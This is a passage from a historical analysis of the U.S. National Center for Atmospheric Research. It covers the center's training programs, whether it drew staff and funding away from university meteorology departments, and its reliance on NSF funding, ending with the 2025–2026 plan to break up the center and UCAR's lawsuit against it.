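| October 1964 | Max C. Fleischmann Foundation | $30,000 |
| Fall 1968 | Public Service Company of Colorado | $7,500 over three years |
| Fall 1968 | IBM | $500 |
| January 1970 | UCAR's own reserve fund | $15,000 |

UCAR awarded two fellowships in 1963 and one more in 1964. The $73,000 in the table would have paid for about 18 years of graduate study at the 1959 rate, and was less than 1% of what NCAR received from NSF in fiscal year 1968 alone. One or two extra students a year would have been noticeable in the mid-1950s, when the country produced ten doctorates in meteorology a year, but could not have done much to end the shortage.

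### Visiting scientists

Several scientists from UCAR's member universities and elsewhere spent the summer of 1961 at NCAR. Walter Orr Roberts called the program highly effective and predicted that NCAR's first publications would come from the visitors' work with the permanent staff. He was reporting to his own trustees after a single summer, so his assessment is only weak evidence of success.

Visits raised the question of who should pay. In October 1961, a committee on joint appointments between NCAR and the universities, led by Morris Neiburger of UCLA, recommended that a visitor should neither gain nor lose money by coming, and that the main test of an appointment should be whether it advanced the atmospheric sciences as a whole. The committee otherwise wanted to give Roberts as much freedom as possible until NCAR had enough experience to write detailed rules. The first recommendation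 was sensible, because paying visitors more than their universities did could easily have turned a visit into a job offer, while many professors could not have afforded to come for less.

The trustees approved a policy on visiting scientists in October 1962. The policy later changed the status of the High Altitude Observatory's staff, some of whom also held posts at the University of Colorado. From July 1, 1964, each of them had to hold an appointment from the university or NCAR, but not both. Those who worked for the university then had the same standing at the observatory as visitors from any other campus, which ended a privilege that no other UCAR member had.

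The policy did not persuade people to stay longer. In the first few years most visitors came for a summer or less, whereas the Blue Book had expected visitors to make up about half of the scientific staff. A professor can finish a paper in a summer but will struggle to learn a new subject or build an instrument. One exception was a fellowship in memory of Carl-Gustaf Rossby, which UCAR and the American Meteorological Society agreed on in 1963. The society would choose a distinguished scholar to spend six months at NCAR.

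### The Advanced Study Program

In the fall of 1963 NCAR's staff proposed a program for people who could stay for a year. Senior scholars would give lectures and seminars on advanced research topics. About ten scientists a year would attend, see a wide range of problems in the field, and then choose some to work on in depth. The staff wanted both recent PhDs and older ones who had had little chance to do research.

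They also hoped to attract people from what Hallgren calls the "allied sciences". She does not name these, but they presumably included physics, chemistry and mathematics, which the Academy committee had thought could supply the people meteorology lacked. A new physics PhD could try atmospheric research for a year without giving up physics for good.

Philip Thompson, the head of the Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences, took charge of the new program, which became known as the Advanced Study Program, and William Kellogg replaced him at the laboratory. A shortage of funds limited the program to three postdoctoral appointments in 1964. There were five for 1965–66 and ten for 1966–67, when the program reached its planned size. UCAR's *The Nineteen Sixties* (2010) describes a lecture series that evolved into a postdoctoral program, but in Hallgren's account the yearly appointments were part of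 the plan from the start.

The program also included established scientists, such as William Swinbank, who was working there in 1969 when NCAR chose him to direct the National Hail Research Experiment.

In 1966 the program began holding summer colloquia, at which invited scientists lectured on a single topic to an audience that included graduate students. The High Altitude Observatory had held a similar event ten years earlier, a six-week seminar on the sun and the weather that 25 people from around the country attended. The observatory and the University of Colorado's department of astro-geophysics helped sponsor several of the new colloquia.

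The program got its own building at a time when NCAR could not get federal money for construction. Roberts applied to the Fleischmann Foundation in January 1967. The foundation eventually gave $125,000, UCAR and the El Pomar Foundation gave $25,000 each, and the contractors contributed $2,800. NSF had said it might deed an acre of the mesa for the building if a private donor appeared. It did so and agreed to pay for the building's upkeep. In return, UCAR would hand over the land and the building to the government after 25 years. The fellows and UCAR's president moved into the building in July 1969.

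### NCAR's scientists as professors

All these programs brought people to Boulder. In January 1965 Roberts proposed sending NCAR scientists to universities as affiliate professors. NCAR scientists had no students of their own and no regular reason to visit a campus. Under the plan, a scientist would join a university's faculty for several years while keeping his job at NCAR. The executive committee liked the idea and approved the first appointment in principle, for Patrick Squires at Colorado State University.

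A committee of trustees endorsed the program that October, with these terms:

- An appointment lasted three years.
- The scientist had to spend at least one full semester at the university during that time, and NCAR paid half his salary while he was there.
- NCAR paid the whole cost of shorter visits, up to six weeks a year.

Roberts had suggested a semester every two years, so the final terms required a little less of the scientists' time. They were still fairly generous to the universities, which got a part-time professor for half a semester's salary. However, six weeks a year is not long for supervising a doctoral student, especially at a university far from Boulder. Hallgren does not say how many scientists became affiliate professors.

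### Summer courses

Students also needed training to use NCAR's aircraft and computers. Few departments had such equipment, so most students had little chance to learn how to plan a research flight or write a program. NCAR's facilities were open to everyone, but they were of little use to people without these skills.

In the summer of 1966, the aviation facility gave graduate students an eight-week course on what aircraft can and cannot do as research tools. The computing facility started a similar course on using high-speed computers in atmospheric research, just after NCAR finished installing its Control Data 6600. Both courses were still running at the end of the decade.

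The Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences had done something similar for established scientists in 1965. It organized a workshop with NASA and the Weather Bureau to explain the latest satellite data to university researchers and involve them in the national weather satellite program. Weather satellites had been in orbit for only five years, so professors needed the instruction as much as their students.

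### What became of the fellows

The Advanced Study Program has trained several hundred postdoctoral fellows. UCAR's *A seedbed of greatness* (2014), published for the program's 50th anniversary, claimed that more than 500 alumni held prominent positions at UCAR's member universities, at NCAR, in government, and in private and nongovernmental organizations. At ten fellows a year for 50 years, 500 is about the total number of people who had ever been fellows. They cannot all have held prominent positions in 2014, when the earliest would have been at or past retirement age.

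NSF NCAR's *ASP Postdoctoral Fellowship Program* claims, more believably, that the program has sponsored more than 500 scientists, many of whom hold prominent positions. It still gave that total in May 2026. If NCAR has kept appointing about ten fellows a year, the true figure is probably closer to 600.

In *Improving Postdoctoral Training Programs through Alumni Perspectives and Experiences*, Haacker, Vara and colleagues (2024) examined alumni's careers, job satisfaction and experience of mentoring. About half were working in academia, but alumni were changing jobs more often and increasingly pursuing careers outside it. Women felt less supported by their employers than men did, both in advancing their careers and in service work such as mentoring. The study concluded that future fellows would need training in leadership, grant writing and project management as well as in research and teaching.

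Alumni who have stayed in the field are easier to find and have more reason to answer than those who left, so a study like this may make the program look more successful than it was. The best protection is to trace nearly everyone. Berkeley Lab (2021), a large government laboratory in California, found current career information for 95% of the postdocs who had worked there between 2015 and April 2020, more than a thousand people. Of these, 37.2% worked for companies, 34.2% for academic institutions and 21.5% for government. Only 53% of those in academia had faculty positions.

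NCAR's alumni were more likely than Berkeley's to work in academia, but this does not mean NCAR trained them better. Berkeley's postdocs worked in different fields, some of which offer many more jobs in industry. They had also all left recently, while NCAR's alumni include people who started their careers in the 1960s.

The more basic problem is that NCAR chose its fellows because they were promising. Weather Fanatics (2014), a blog that reposted a news story about the anniversary, reported that the program took ten people a year from 120 to 130 applicants, according to Chris Davis, its director at the time. Someone chosen from such a competitive pool has a good chance of a successful career without the fellowship, so even if every alumnus had become a full professor, that alone would not show how much the program had helped.

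A fairer test would compare the fellows with the applicants who just missed being chosen. The two groups would have had similar records when they applied, so a large difference in their later careers would be reasonable evidence that the fellowship mattered. With ten fellows a year, NCAR would have to combine many years of applications to get a clear answer. Counting the fellows who came from outside meteorology and stayed in atmospheric research would also help show whether the aims of 1963 were met.

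Alumni accounts give some idea of how the program may have helped. Russ Schumacher of Colorado State told UCAR that its great advantage was independence, because fellows could follow their own ideas and still consult some of the world's leading atmospheric scientists. Lance Bosart of the University at Albany, who helped lead the 2012 colloquium, said that universities find such events difficult to organize and that NCAR has the resources and experience. UCAR was collecting tributes for an anniversary, so it was unlikely to print complaints, but Bosart's point is practical and does not depend on how successful the fellows were.

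### The programs in 2026

NCAR went on recruiting visitors and fellows in 2026, although NSF had invited proposals in January for restructuring the center. It now also justifies the training on national grounds. NSF NCAR's *Vital, integrated research in Earth system science* presents it as a way to maintain the country's competitive edge. The main programs are:

- **Postdoctoral fellowships.** These now last two years. Fellows work with NCAR's staff but choose their own research and are responsible for carrying it out, according to NSF NCAR (2025). Physicists, chemists and applied mathematicians can apply, as can economists, biologists and geographers. NSF NCAR's *ASP Postdoctoral Fellowship application questionnaire* asks candidates which laboratory would suit their project and which scientists they would like to work with.
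- **Graduate visits.** Students come for three to twelve months to work on their university theses. NSF NCAR's *Graduate Visitor Program* was accepting applications for 2027.
- **Faculty fellowships.** Professors at American universities work in residence at NCAR. The latest deadline was October 8, 2026, according to NSF NCAR's *Faculty Fellowship Program*. In 2014 the program also helped NCAR's scientists take sabbaticals at universities, much as the affiliate professorships had done.
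- **The summer colloquium.** NCAR scheduled the 2026 session for July 13 to 24, on how communities can withstand several natural hazards at once. It offered to pay travel and living expenses for 25 graduate students, as NSF NCAR's *2026 EdEc ASP Summer Colloquium* (2026) announced.

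## Did NCAR strengthen or weaken university departments?

NCAR lent professors its aircraft and computers and trained some of their students. But it also hired from the same small field as their departments and depended on an agency that funded those departments too. This created a danger usually called crowding out, in which a central laboratory draws away staff, students or money that universities would otherwise have had. A laboratory might also take over the most interesting research problems and leave professors with the rest.

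### An argument over 300 people

In April 1958, while the University Committee was preparing its First Progress Report, its planners estimated that the institute would employ 300 people within five years. Henry Houghton, the committee's chairman, and Morris Neiburger of UCLA objected that finding so many people would strip the universities of professional meteorologists. Horace Byers cut the figure to 200 and, as Hallgren relates, pointed out that many of the staff would be computer specialists, technicians and engineers, not meteorologists.

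Byers's point about who would be on the staff mattered more than the cut, which did not last. Ten months later the Blue Book proposed 550 employees, of whom only 25 to 30 would be permanent atmospheric scientists.

When the committee surveyed the departments in March 1958, the 15 that replied wanted 100 to 125 more professional staff in the longer term. Together with the institute, they would be looking for 125 to 155 people, while the country was expected to produce about 60 doctorates in meteorology over six years. Some of the university posts would not have required a doctorate, and physicists or chemists could have filled others. But Houghton and Neiburger were right that there were not enough meteorologists for both the institute and the departments.

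### Did NCAR take the universities' staff?

Some department heads thought NCAR weakened university departments. Hallgren writes that NCAR was recruiting vigorously in 1961 despite their displeasure, and cites a May 1961 letter from Seymour Hess of Florida State to Philip Thompson at NCAR. Hess had led the University Committee's study of the shortage of meteorologists, so he knew how hard it would be to replace anyone who left.

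Some of NCAR's early scientists came from outside meteorology departments. Thompson came from the Air Force, and about 14 scientists with doctorates arrived when the High Altitude Observatory merged with UCAR. Some people also left NCAR for universities. Aksel Wiin-Nielsen, for example, joined NCAR in 1961 and was at the University of Michigan by the spring of 1964. A full list of where NCAR's first scientists had worked before would be much better evidence than these few cases. In March 1965 the Evaluation and Goals Committee, whose members were all university scientists, advised NCAR to look for scientific leaders anywhere, not just in universities. The committee may have wanted to protect the departments, or simply to find the best people.

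Universities were starting new doctoral programs in the early 1960s, which was why UCAR came under pressure to admit more members. They would probably have struggled to start or maintain such programs if NCAR had seriously damaged their departments. NCAR was hiring heavily in those years, so it cannot have stripped the field as a whole of faculty. It could still have hurt a particular department by hiring a professor the department could not replace, which may be what the department heads were complaining about.

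The danger diminished as the field grew. The 1959 plan included 108 scientists, equal to about 11 years of the country's doctorates in the field at the mid-1950s rate. The National Research Council's *Strategic Guidance for the National Science Foundation's Support of the Atmospheric Sciences* (2007) counted about 220 scientists at NCAR, along with 100 associate scientists and 620 support staff. By the late 1990s, American universities were awarding 133 doctorates in atmospheric science a year, enough to match those 220 scientists in about 20 months.

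By the late 1990s, universities were not the main employer of new PhDs. *The Changing Context for Atmospheric Science*, the historical chapter of the National Academies' review, reports that among people who earned doctorates from 1997 through 1999, 52 had gone to private companies, 46 to civilian government and 32 to university faculties. The chapter also found that the field had never had an acute shortage of trained people or a period of oversupply. This finding is hard to reconcile with the shortage of the 1950s, but it is reasonable evidence that NCAR was not depriving universities of staff in later decades.

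### What NCAR asked for and what it got

The founders worried about money as much as staff. In March 1958 Houghton heard contradictory reports from the Defense Department. Two of its research offices thought they might have even less money than before, while Earl Droessler, who then worked there, indicated that funds for basic atmospheric research would rise by about 25%. That July he urged the Defense and Commerce Departments to keep paying for university research and assured the universities that NSF was willing to pay for more research on their campuses.

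NCAR's budgets turned out much smaller than its founders had planned. Hallgren gives these figures:

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Received ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 1964 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 1965 | 13.6, plus 11.3 for a computer | 7.8 |
| 1966 | – | 10.32 |
| 1968 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| 1969 | 11.4 | 10.45 |

The 1969 figure is a spending limit that NSF imposed. In 1968, NCAR got more than it had asked for only because Congress let it buy two aircraft outright instead of paying for them gradually. For 1971, NCAR requested $30.6 million, and NSF asked Congress for $15.2 million.

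The Blue Book proposed spending $42.7 million in fiscal years 1963 through 1965. NCAR received $21.8 million, about half as much. By providing less, Congress and NSF reduced any risk that the center would deprive universities of funds, but the difference didn't necessarily go to the universities.

NCAR was still expensive compared with grants. The National Science Foundation's *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1963* lists $107.2 million in spending on basic research projects in all fields. NCAR's $5 million was equivalent to about 5% of that. The *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1964* lists $112.4 million in project grants, including $51.0 million for mathematics and the physical sciences. NCAR's $9 million was equivalent to 8% of all the grants and more than a sixth of those in mathematics and the physical sciences. The proportion would be higher still for grants in meteorology alone.

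Between those two years NCAR's budget rose by $4 million, while NSF's grants for all the sciences combined rose by about $5.2 million. A chemist or biologist might reasonably have resented that. However, the 1964 budget included construction money, and UCAR signed a $4.56 million contract for the mesa laboratory that June. If all of that money came from the 1964 budget, NCAR had only about $4.4 million for everything else.

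In 1963 UCAR appointed a committee to ask scientists whether the field had enough money. The committee sent questionnaires to about 80 people and got 51 replies. Its chairman was Walter Orr Roberts, NCAR's director, and one of the other three members was Daniel Rex, who ran NCAR's facilities, so a professor who thought NCAR was getting too much money would have had to say so to NCAR's own managers.

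### NCAR's share of the atmospheric budget

The figures are better for later years. The National Academies traced how the NSF division that funds atmospheric science divided its budget over about three decades. In 1996 dollars, that budget grew from $122 million in 1972 to $196 million in 2004.

| Use of the budget | 1972 (%) | 2004 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Core research grants | 50 | 38 |
| Science at NCAR | 23 | 18 |
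| Facilities at NCAR and universities | 23 | 33 |

Most of the remaining money in 2004 went to programs that NSF ran across many fields, such as one on information technology.

The National Research Council reported that some people wondered whether NCAR and UCAR had grown too large, perhaps at the expense of university research. It answered that NSF's support for NCAR had closely tracked its support for individual researchers for 30 years, and that both had declined relative to its support for facilities. The table supports this, showing that NSF spent 46 cents on science at NCAR for every dollar in core grants in 1972 and 47 cents in 2004.

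But this comparison leaves out NCAR's aircraft, computers and other equipment, which the table counts under facilities. A rough estimate of the center's whole share is possible for 2004:

1. NCAR's total income in fiscal year 2004 was $138 million, and about a third came from sources other than NSF. NSF therefore provided about $92 million.
2. The atmospheric division's $196 million in 1996 dollars was worth roughly $230 million at 2004 prices.
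3. If nearly all of NSF's money for NCAR came from that division, NCAR received about 40% of its budget.

By this estimate, the center received about as much money as all the core grants combined. Some of its money probably came from other parts of NSF, which would make its true share lower. Still, "closely tracks" is a rather generous description of a system in which one laboratory cost as much as roughly 300 new grants a year plus the older grants still running.

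Universities got some of this money back in services. The average grant paid about $127,000 a year, and a professor might also receive computer time or flights. NCAR scientists often worked on university projects as unpaid partners. Facilities accounted for most of the change between 1972 and 2004, and many of their users were professors.

There are also few signs that university research was shrinking. Core grants rose from about $61 million to $74 million after inflation, although the review called them roughly constant. For two decades the division had approved between 40% and 50% of proposals, with little trend, even as the number of proposals grew. Its grants supported an average of 570 graduate students a year, more than half of those enrolled in atmospheric science departments. Grants might have grown much faster without NCAR, so these figures do not rule out crowding out, but they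 do rule out the stronger claim that university research shrank while NCAR grew.

In 1964 the trustees chose to rely on NSF alone for regular operations, partly to reduce competition with universities for research money. But by 2004 NCAR was getting about $46 million a year, a third of its income, from other sources, including federal agencies that also funded university research. Some of this money paid for applied work that few departments would have wanted, but NCAR was probably competing with them for some of the rest.

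### Did NCAR take the best problems?

A central laboratory can harm university departments by doing research faster than they can, even if it doesn't hire their staff or use their money. With the best computer and a large team, it can finish a project before a professor with two students has properly started.

In 1966, Robert Fleagle's committee complained that NCAR was slow to take on projects too large for a university, which implied that its work overlapped with the departments'. The National Research Council made a similar but milder criticism in 2007, when it found that some parts of NCAR collaborated with universities and others competed with them. The council thought that gathering most of the experts in one organization, and inviting a few outsiders when necessary, could be easier than coordinating scientists in many places. It wanted NCAR's managers to reward collaboration and to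 consult more widely before starting initiatives in new subjects, such as the then-recent ones on water and the biology of the earth system.

These complaints are plausible, but university scientists also worked on important problems. Edward Lorenz, an MIT professor with Air Force funding, made one of the most influential discoveries in the field. In 1963 he published a study of three simple equations for the motion of a heated fluid. For some settings, two solutions that began almost identically soon became completely different. The same thing happens in the atmosphere, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather in detail. The result also helped found chaos theory, which mathematicians and physicists then took up.

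Other scientists used large computer models to investigate the same limit. Jule Charney worried that governments were planning an expensive international program to enable two-week forecasts without knowing whether such forecasts were possible. At a conference in Boulder, he persuaded researchers with models of the global atmosphere to make pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. In these forecasts, small errors doubled in about five days. The problem required both a theorist working alone and several large modeling groups, so a center and the universities did not have to compete over it.

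Universities also came to run large equipment themselves. By 2007 Colorado State was operating a radar and Wyoming a research aircraft for scientists from many institutions. Cornell ran two enormous radio observatories in Puerto Rico and Peru. NSF's annual spending on atmospheric facilities outside NCAR had risen by $27 million since 1982.

Starting in 1989, NSF also funded temporary research centers at universities. One at the University of Oklahoma worked on predicting severe local storms for 11 years, with funding of $0.9 million to $1.5 million a year. Another, led by Boston University from 2002, received $4 million a year to build a model of how disturbances travel from the sun to the earth. The Boston center included research groups at eight universities, and NCAR was a major partner.

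This is good evidence against the charge that NCAR took over all the big problems. It also raises doubts about the original case for a center, because the University Committee had argued that a university with a project on this scale would neglect its teaching. The university centers had to spend about a fifth of their money on education and diversity programs, so their sponsor at least tried to prevent such neglect. But they started when departments were much larger than in 1958, and the same plan might not have worked then.

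### The growth of the field

NCAR's supporters can point to a remarkable expansion in the universities. The National Academies give these figures:

| Period | UCAR members | Doctorates a year | NSF atmospheric funding ($ million a year, 1996 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | 14 | 10 | 16.3 in 1958, 53.9 in 1959 |
| 1976–1980 | 46 | 84 | 119 |
| 1996–2000 | 68 | 133 | 144 |

The number of doctorates rose about eightfold in the first 20 years and by more than half in the next 20. This is better evidence than the number of UCAR members, which is only a rough guide to the number of doctoral programs because UCAR changed its rules and some universities joined years after starting a program.

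NCAR's effect on university departments is hard to isolate because many other things changed too. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, and every field of American science soon had more money. That fall the Air Force had been planning sharp research cuts that would have affected universities around the country. By the end of October it had promised to keep supporting the High Altitude Observatory, a decision Hallgren attributes to Sputnik and to widespread protests by scientists.

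NSF's spending on atmospheric science more than tripled between 1958 and 1959, before Congress had approved any money for the institute. The jump may partly reflect a change in what NSF counted. But between 1958 and the late 1970s, NSF's funding rose about sevenfold, nearly as much as the number of doctorates. The simplest explanation is that more money paid for more students. NCAR's share of that money could have helped train them, or the universities might have trained even more if they had received it directly.

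Other causes had little to do with NCAR. Public concern about air pollution, and later about climate change, created new subjects and new jobs. Students from abroad also made a large contribution. In the decade before the 2007 review, people on temporary visas earned 30 to 40% of the doctorates.

Degree trends seem to favor NCAR, but the comparison is weak. Knox, a University of Georgia researcher who studied meteorology enrollment, found that the number of Americans earning bachelor's degrees in the physical sciences fell by 7% between 1968 and 2004, while the total number of bachelor's degrees more than doubled. Atmospheric science was producing many more doctorates during much of that time. This compares undergraduates with doctoral students, and physics and astronomy also had shared laboratories. Oceanography would be a fairer comparison because its researchers worked at several separate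 institutions, such as Woods Hole and Scripps, but the Navy's interest in the oceans would make the results hard to interpret.

Comparing meteorology departments with one another might be more useful. In March 1965 UCAR's Council of Members approved a plan for each member to report every year on its research and degrees. If those reports survive, a historian could combine them with NCAR's hiring records to check whether the departments that lost people in the early 1960s grew more slowly than the others, and whether departments grew faster once they began using NCAR's computers and aircraft. The departments that used these facilities most were probably the more energetic ones anyway, so the historian should also compare each department with its own earlier record.

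### The 2007 verdict

The National Research Council concluded that NCAR and university grants had complementary roles, and that the balance among NSF's ways of supporting the field was "approximately right". It recommended no significant change and said that many other scientific communities envied the arrangement.

NSF's atmospheric division had asked the National Academies for the study, and the committee relied partly on the views of scientists in the field. Many of them depended on the division for money, which gave them some reason to soften their criticism. But professors who lost grants because of NCAR would have had a strong reason to complain, and the committee did report the complaint about the center's size. The committee's judgment that the system worked well is fairly convincing. It had less evidence that the balance was right, because it could not observe what the departments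 would have done with more of the money.

By 2007, the growing cost of equipment was the main threat to university grants. The evidence gives less reason to worry about NCAR's resident scientists, whose share of the budget had fallen. Universities had wanted a center largely because they could not afford aircraft and computers. The National Academies warned that unless the division's budget grew faster than inflation, the money to buy and maintain facilities would have to come from research.

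## One funder, from 1961 to 2026

The universities planning the institute in May 1958 generally did not want it to get all its government support from one agency. By April 1964 UCAR's trustees had decided that NSF alone should pay for NCAR's regular operations. The agency remained the main sponsor for the next six decades, but in December 2025 the White House announced that NSF would break up the center.

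### From 10% to a single source

In 1963 Walter Orr Roberts asked the trustees for a policy on money from other federal agencies. That April they resolved to seek no more from them than about 10% of what NSF provided for running the center. The limit would have been about $900,000 in fiscal year 1964. Hallgren notes that private gifts had never been controversial.

The limit lasted a year. Officials in Washington kept cutting NCAR's budget requests, and it began to look as if NSF would not pay for the large computer, so the trustees debated the policy again. They could have asked more agencies for help, but Roberts wanted to rely on NSF, for two reasons:

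- One agency would take full responsibility for NCAR. If several agencies each paid for part of it, none of them might feel obliged to keep it going.
- NCAR would be a single item in NSF's budget, so it would compete less with universities for grants for separate projects.

In April 1964 the trustees confirmed that NCAR would operate on NSF money. UCAR could still make arrangements with other agencies for special items, but not for routine research or facilities. The trustees dropped the 10% limit, which had been hard to apply because the agencies had different budget cycles.

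The troubles of the National Hurricane Research Project, which two government departments had shared, supported Roberts's first reason. But he was accepting the risk that if NSF changed its mind, no other agency would have much of a stake in NCAR. Hallgren does not record whether Roberts and the trustees discussed this. The risk may have seemed small in 1964, when NSF was about to pay for a new laboratory.

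### Exceptions and renewals

NCAR never relied entirely on NSF. In 1963 NASA hired it to fly scientific balloons and work on ballooning technology, and a year later to build a coronagraph for a satellite. The High Altitude Observatory also brought older contracts to NCAR. The Navy had been paying for a balloon-borne coronagraph since 1957, and the Air Force for staff at another solar observatory since 1960. NCAR moved the observatory's regular operations onto NSF funding by the start of fiscal year 1964, but some of the outside contracts continued for years.

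By 2004, other sponsors were giving NCAR half as much as NSF did, five times the 1963 limit. The policy now described the center's basic budget better than its total income.

UCAR has managed NCAR without interruption since 1960. It first worked under a contract and now works under a cooperative agreement, a form of federal financial assistance for a public purpose. NSF and UCAR signed one in 2018, according to The Org's *UCAR*, and the 2023 renewal runs through 2028.

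An NSF grants officer can end the agreement in whole or in part, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Documents Show Real Reason* reports that the government filed a version of the agreement in court on April 23, 2026, seven weeks after the group asked NSF to release it.

### The plan to break up NCAR

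The plan came from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees federal agencies' spending. In a November 19, 2025, memo, its staff proposed turning some of NCAR's facilities into independent organizations or attaching them to existing ones. A draft memo indicates that the office's director, Russell Vought, approved a breakup that month, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

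On December 16 Vought announced on social media that NSF would break up NCAR and that any vital activities would move to another organization or place. Nobody had told UCAR or NCAR. NSF confirmed the next day that it was reviewing the center's structure. NSF's *Intent to restructure critical weather science infrastructure* said the agency remained committed to excellent facilities for weather modeling and space weather, and would ask researchers and other agencies for their views.

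NSF issued its request on January 23, 2026, with a deadline of March 13. It sought another operator for the supercomputing center in Wyoming, was considering whether to transfer or dispose of the two research aircraft, and invited proposals for new ownership of the mesa laboratory. It also asked for ideas for managing the rest of NCAR's work. AIP reported that budget office staff had discussed "taking action against" climate research at two of NCAR's laboratories in private emails of December 17.

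On February 12, without waiting for the replies, NSF notified NCAR that it had decided to transfer the supercomputing center to another operator. Steven Ellis, an NSF program director, said later that month that the new operator would be the University of Wyoming or, if necessary, somebody else. UCAR would no longer operate and maintain the machines but would keep the research that depended on them. When UCAR's managers asked Ellis for the reason at a meeting on March 11, he replied, "Because NSF has said so."

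In the February letter, NSF also forbade UCAR and NCAR to comment publicly on the restructuring without its approval. Few laboratories would risk defying such a demand from a sponsor that provides most of their money.

### The administration's reasons

A White House official said NCAR had shifted its focus to climate change in the 1980s and 1990s, when federal funding for it was generous. Restructuring would return the center to its original mission of weather research, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Administration Aims to Dismantle Key Climate Research Hub*. In internal messages, officials also objected to UCAR's diversity programs and to the use of its research to support climate policies. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service, suggested moving some of NCAR's activities to "better-aligned university programs across the country".

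Some of this is reasonable. An elected government may change what research it pays for, and it makes sense to review a center that has had the same manager for 65 years. The suggestion about universities also resembles the National Science Board's 1959 objection.

The claim about the original mission is weaker, because the Blue Book's research plans already included carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Giving the supercomputer a new operator also does not fit the stated aim very well, since weather researchers use it too and the change would not by itself affect what anyone calculates on it.

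NCAR's defenders emphasized its practical achievements. It developed the dropsonde, an instrument dropped from aircraft to measure the air on its way down, and helped refine equipment that detects dangerous changes in wind near airports. In WBHM's *Scientists push back on Trump plan*, UCAR's president, Antonio Busalacchi, said this work had contributed to decades without airliner crashes from that cause. These achievements are good reasons to keep funding the research, but they do not show that one organization has to do all of it. UCAR made a stronger argument about the supercomputing center, where the computers, data storage and staff form a closely connected system, and the staff need months or years of training to run it.

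### Was it retaliation against Colorado?

UCAR says the administration was punishing Colorado. The state's governor, Jared Polis, had refused to release Tina Peters, a former county clerk convicted in 2024 in an election-tampering scheme. On December 15, 2025, the day before Vought's announcement, President Trump called Polis "weak and pathetic". That week the federal government also canceled transportation funding for Colorado and refused two requests for disaster relief. A senior White House official said, apparently in response to questions about NCAR, that Coloradans might be better served by a governor who wanted to work with the president.

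More evidence emerged from a separate lawsuit by Colorado's attorney general. Also on December 15, White House aide Emily Underwood emailed officials from several agencies, calling them to an urgent meeting that day and telling them to come ready to discuss immediate actions they could take "with respect to Colorado". *New evidence shows Boulder climate lab was dismantled* (Booth, 2026) reports that UCAR quoted the email in an amended complaint.

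The November memo complicates this explanation, because the budget office was already planning the breakup a month before that meeting. Most likely, officials disliked NCAR's climate research, and the quarrel with Colorado determined when they acted. But the president had been pressing Polis for months by November, so retaliation may have been part of the plan from the start. In May 2026 Polis halved Peters's sentence and ordered her release. There is no sign that NSF then dropped the plan, which is weak evidence that the Peters case was not the only motive.

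### The lawsuit and the injunction

UCAR sued NSF, NOAA, the Commerce Department, the budget office and several officials on March 16, 2026. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *University Corporation for Atmospheric Research v. National Science Foundation* (2026), UCAR objected to losing the supercomputing center, to unusual reporting requirements, to the limits on public comment and to NOAA's termination of an agreement to fund climate research. On April 3 it asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the center under its management while the case continued.

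At a hearing on May 7, NSF's lawyer, Marianne Kies, argued that the agency had not made a final decision and so had not broken any rules for making one, as Scientific American reported. Judge R. Brooke Jackson disagreed and granted the injunction on June 1. He relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which courts can set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. His reasoning went as follows:

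1. NSF had made a final decision. Its letter of February 12 said so and immediately gave UCAR new duties, such as preparing a revised budget and plans for the handover.
2. NSF had given no reason for the decision. It had never found fault with the way UCAR ran the supercomputing center.
3. NSF had ignored its own procedure by announcing the decision a month before the deadline for comments. It received about 2,500 responses and admitted that it had not yet properly considered them.
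4. UCAR was suffering harm that money could not repair, including the loss of staff who would be very hard to replace.
5. The public had a strong interest in keeping the computers running smoothly, and NSF had not identified any harm that would come from waiting.

Jackson also wrote that retaliation might have played a part and, if so, would be another sign that the decision was arbitrary. He could grant the injunction without settling that question or UCAR's constitutional claims.

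The University of Wyoming, one of UCAR's partners in building the supercomputing center, had filed a brief opposing the injunction. The partners' 2010 agreements allow NSF to order a transfer of ownership and mention the university as a possible recipient, which is probably the best legal argument for NSF's plan. Jackson did not permanently rule out the transfer, and NSF might lawfully reach the same decision if it considered the comments and gave good reasons.

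The injunction covers only the supercomputing center, not the aircraft, the mesa laboratory or the rest of NCAR. The Environmental Defense Fund later sued, on August 20, to stop the closure of NCAR, which it called politically motivated (SEJ, 2026, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*). It argues that the administration has no authority to close the center (Clark, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*). UCAR filed its amended complaint around the beginning of September, asking the court to make the injunction permanent and accusing the government of illegally withholding records.

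### Staff losses

By April 2026, eight of the roughly 60 people who run the supercomputing center had left in about four months, according to Jackson's order (Boulder Reporting Lab, 2026). Four said they left because of the organization's uncertain future. Another 16 people had left other UCAR laboratories and facilities since late January, and nine had left its community programs. UCAR estimated that recruiting and training each replacement would take six months to three years, and said candidates were reluctant to come.

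Some of these people would have left anyway, and UCAR had a legal interest in emphasizing its losses. The total of 33 is small for an organization whose main laboratory employs about 830 people. But losing 13% of a specialized team in a few months is serious, and three empty posts had already reduced the help available to people using the computers. An injunction can't bring back people who have taken other jobs, even if it keeps UCAR in charge of the computers. After the ruling, Waldman (2026) reported in *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center* that equipment had been offered for sale and that several important projects had stopped, perhaps for good.

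### What Congress did

Colorado's two senators, John Hickenlooper and Michael Bennet, responded to Vought's announcement by blocking a deal on five spending bills, according to AIP (2025). Two of the state's representatives, Democrat Joe Neguse and Republican Jeff Hurd, circulated a letter supporting NCAR.

In January 2026 Congress gave NSF and other science agencies budgets fairly similar to the previous year's. This did not protect NCAR, because Congress gives the money to NSF, which decides how much the center gets. The senators' amendments to protect NCAR failed, according to Skeptical Science's *The future of NCAR remains highly uncertain*. Roberts had wanted NCAR to be a single item in one agency's budget. It would have been safer as an item in the spending law itself, because NSF could not have changed that item without going back to Congress.

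### The position in December 2026

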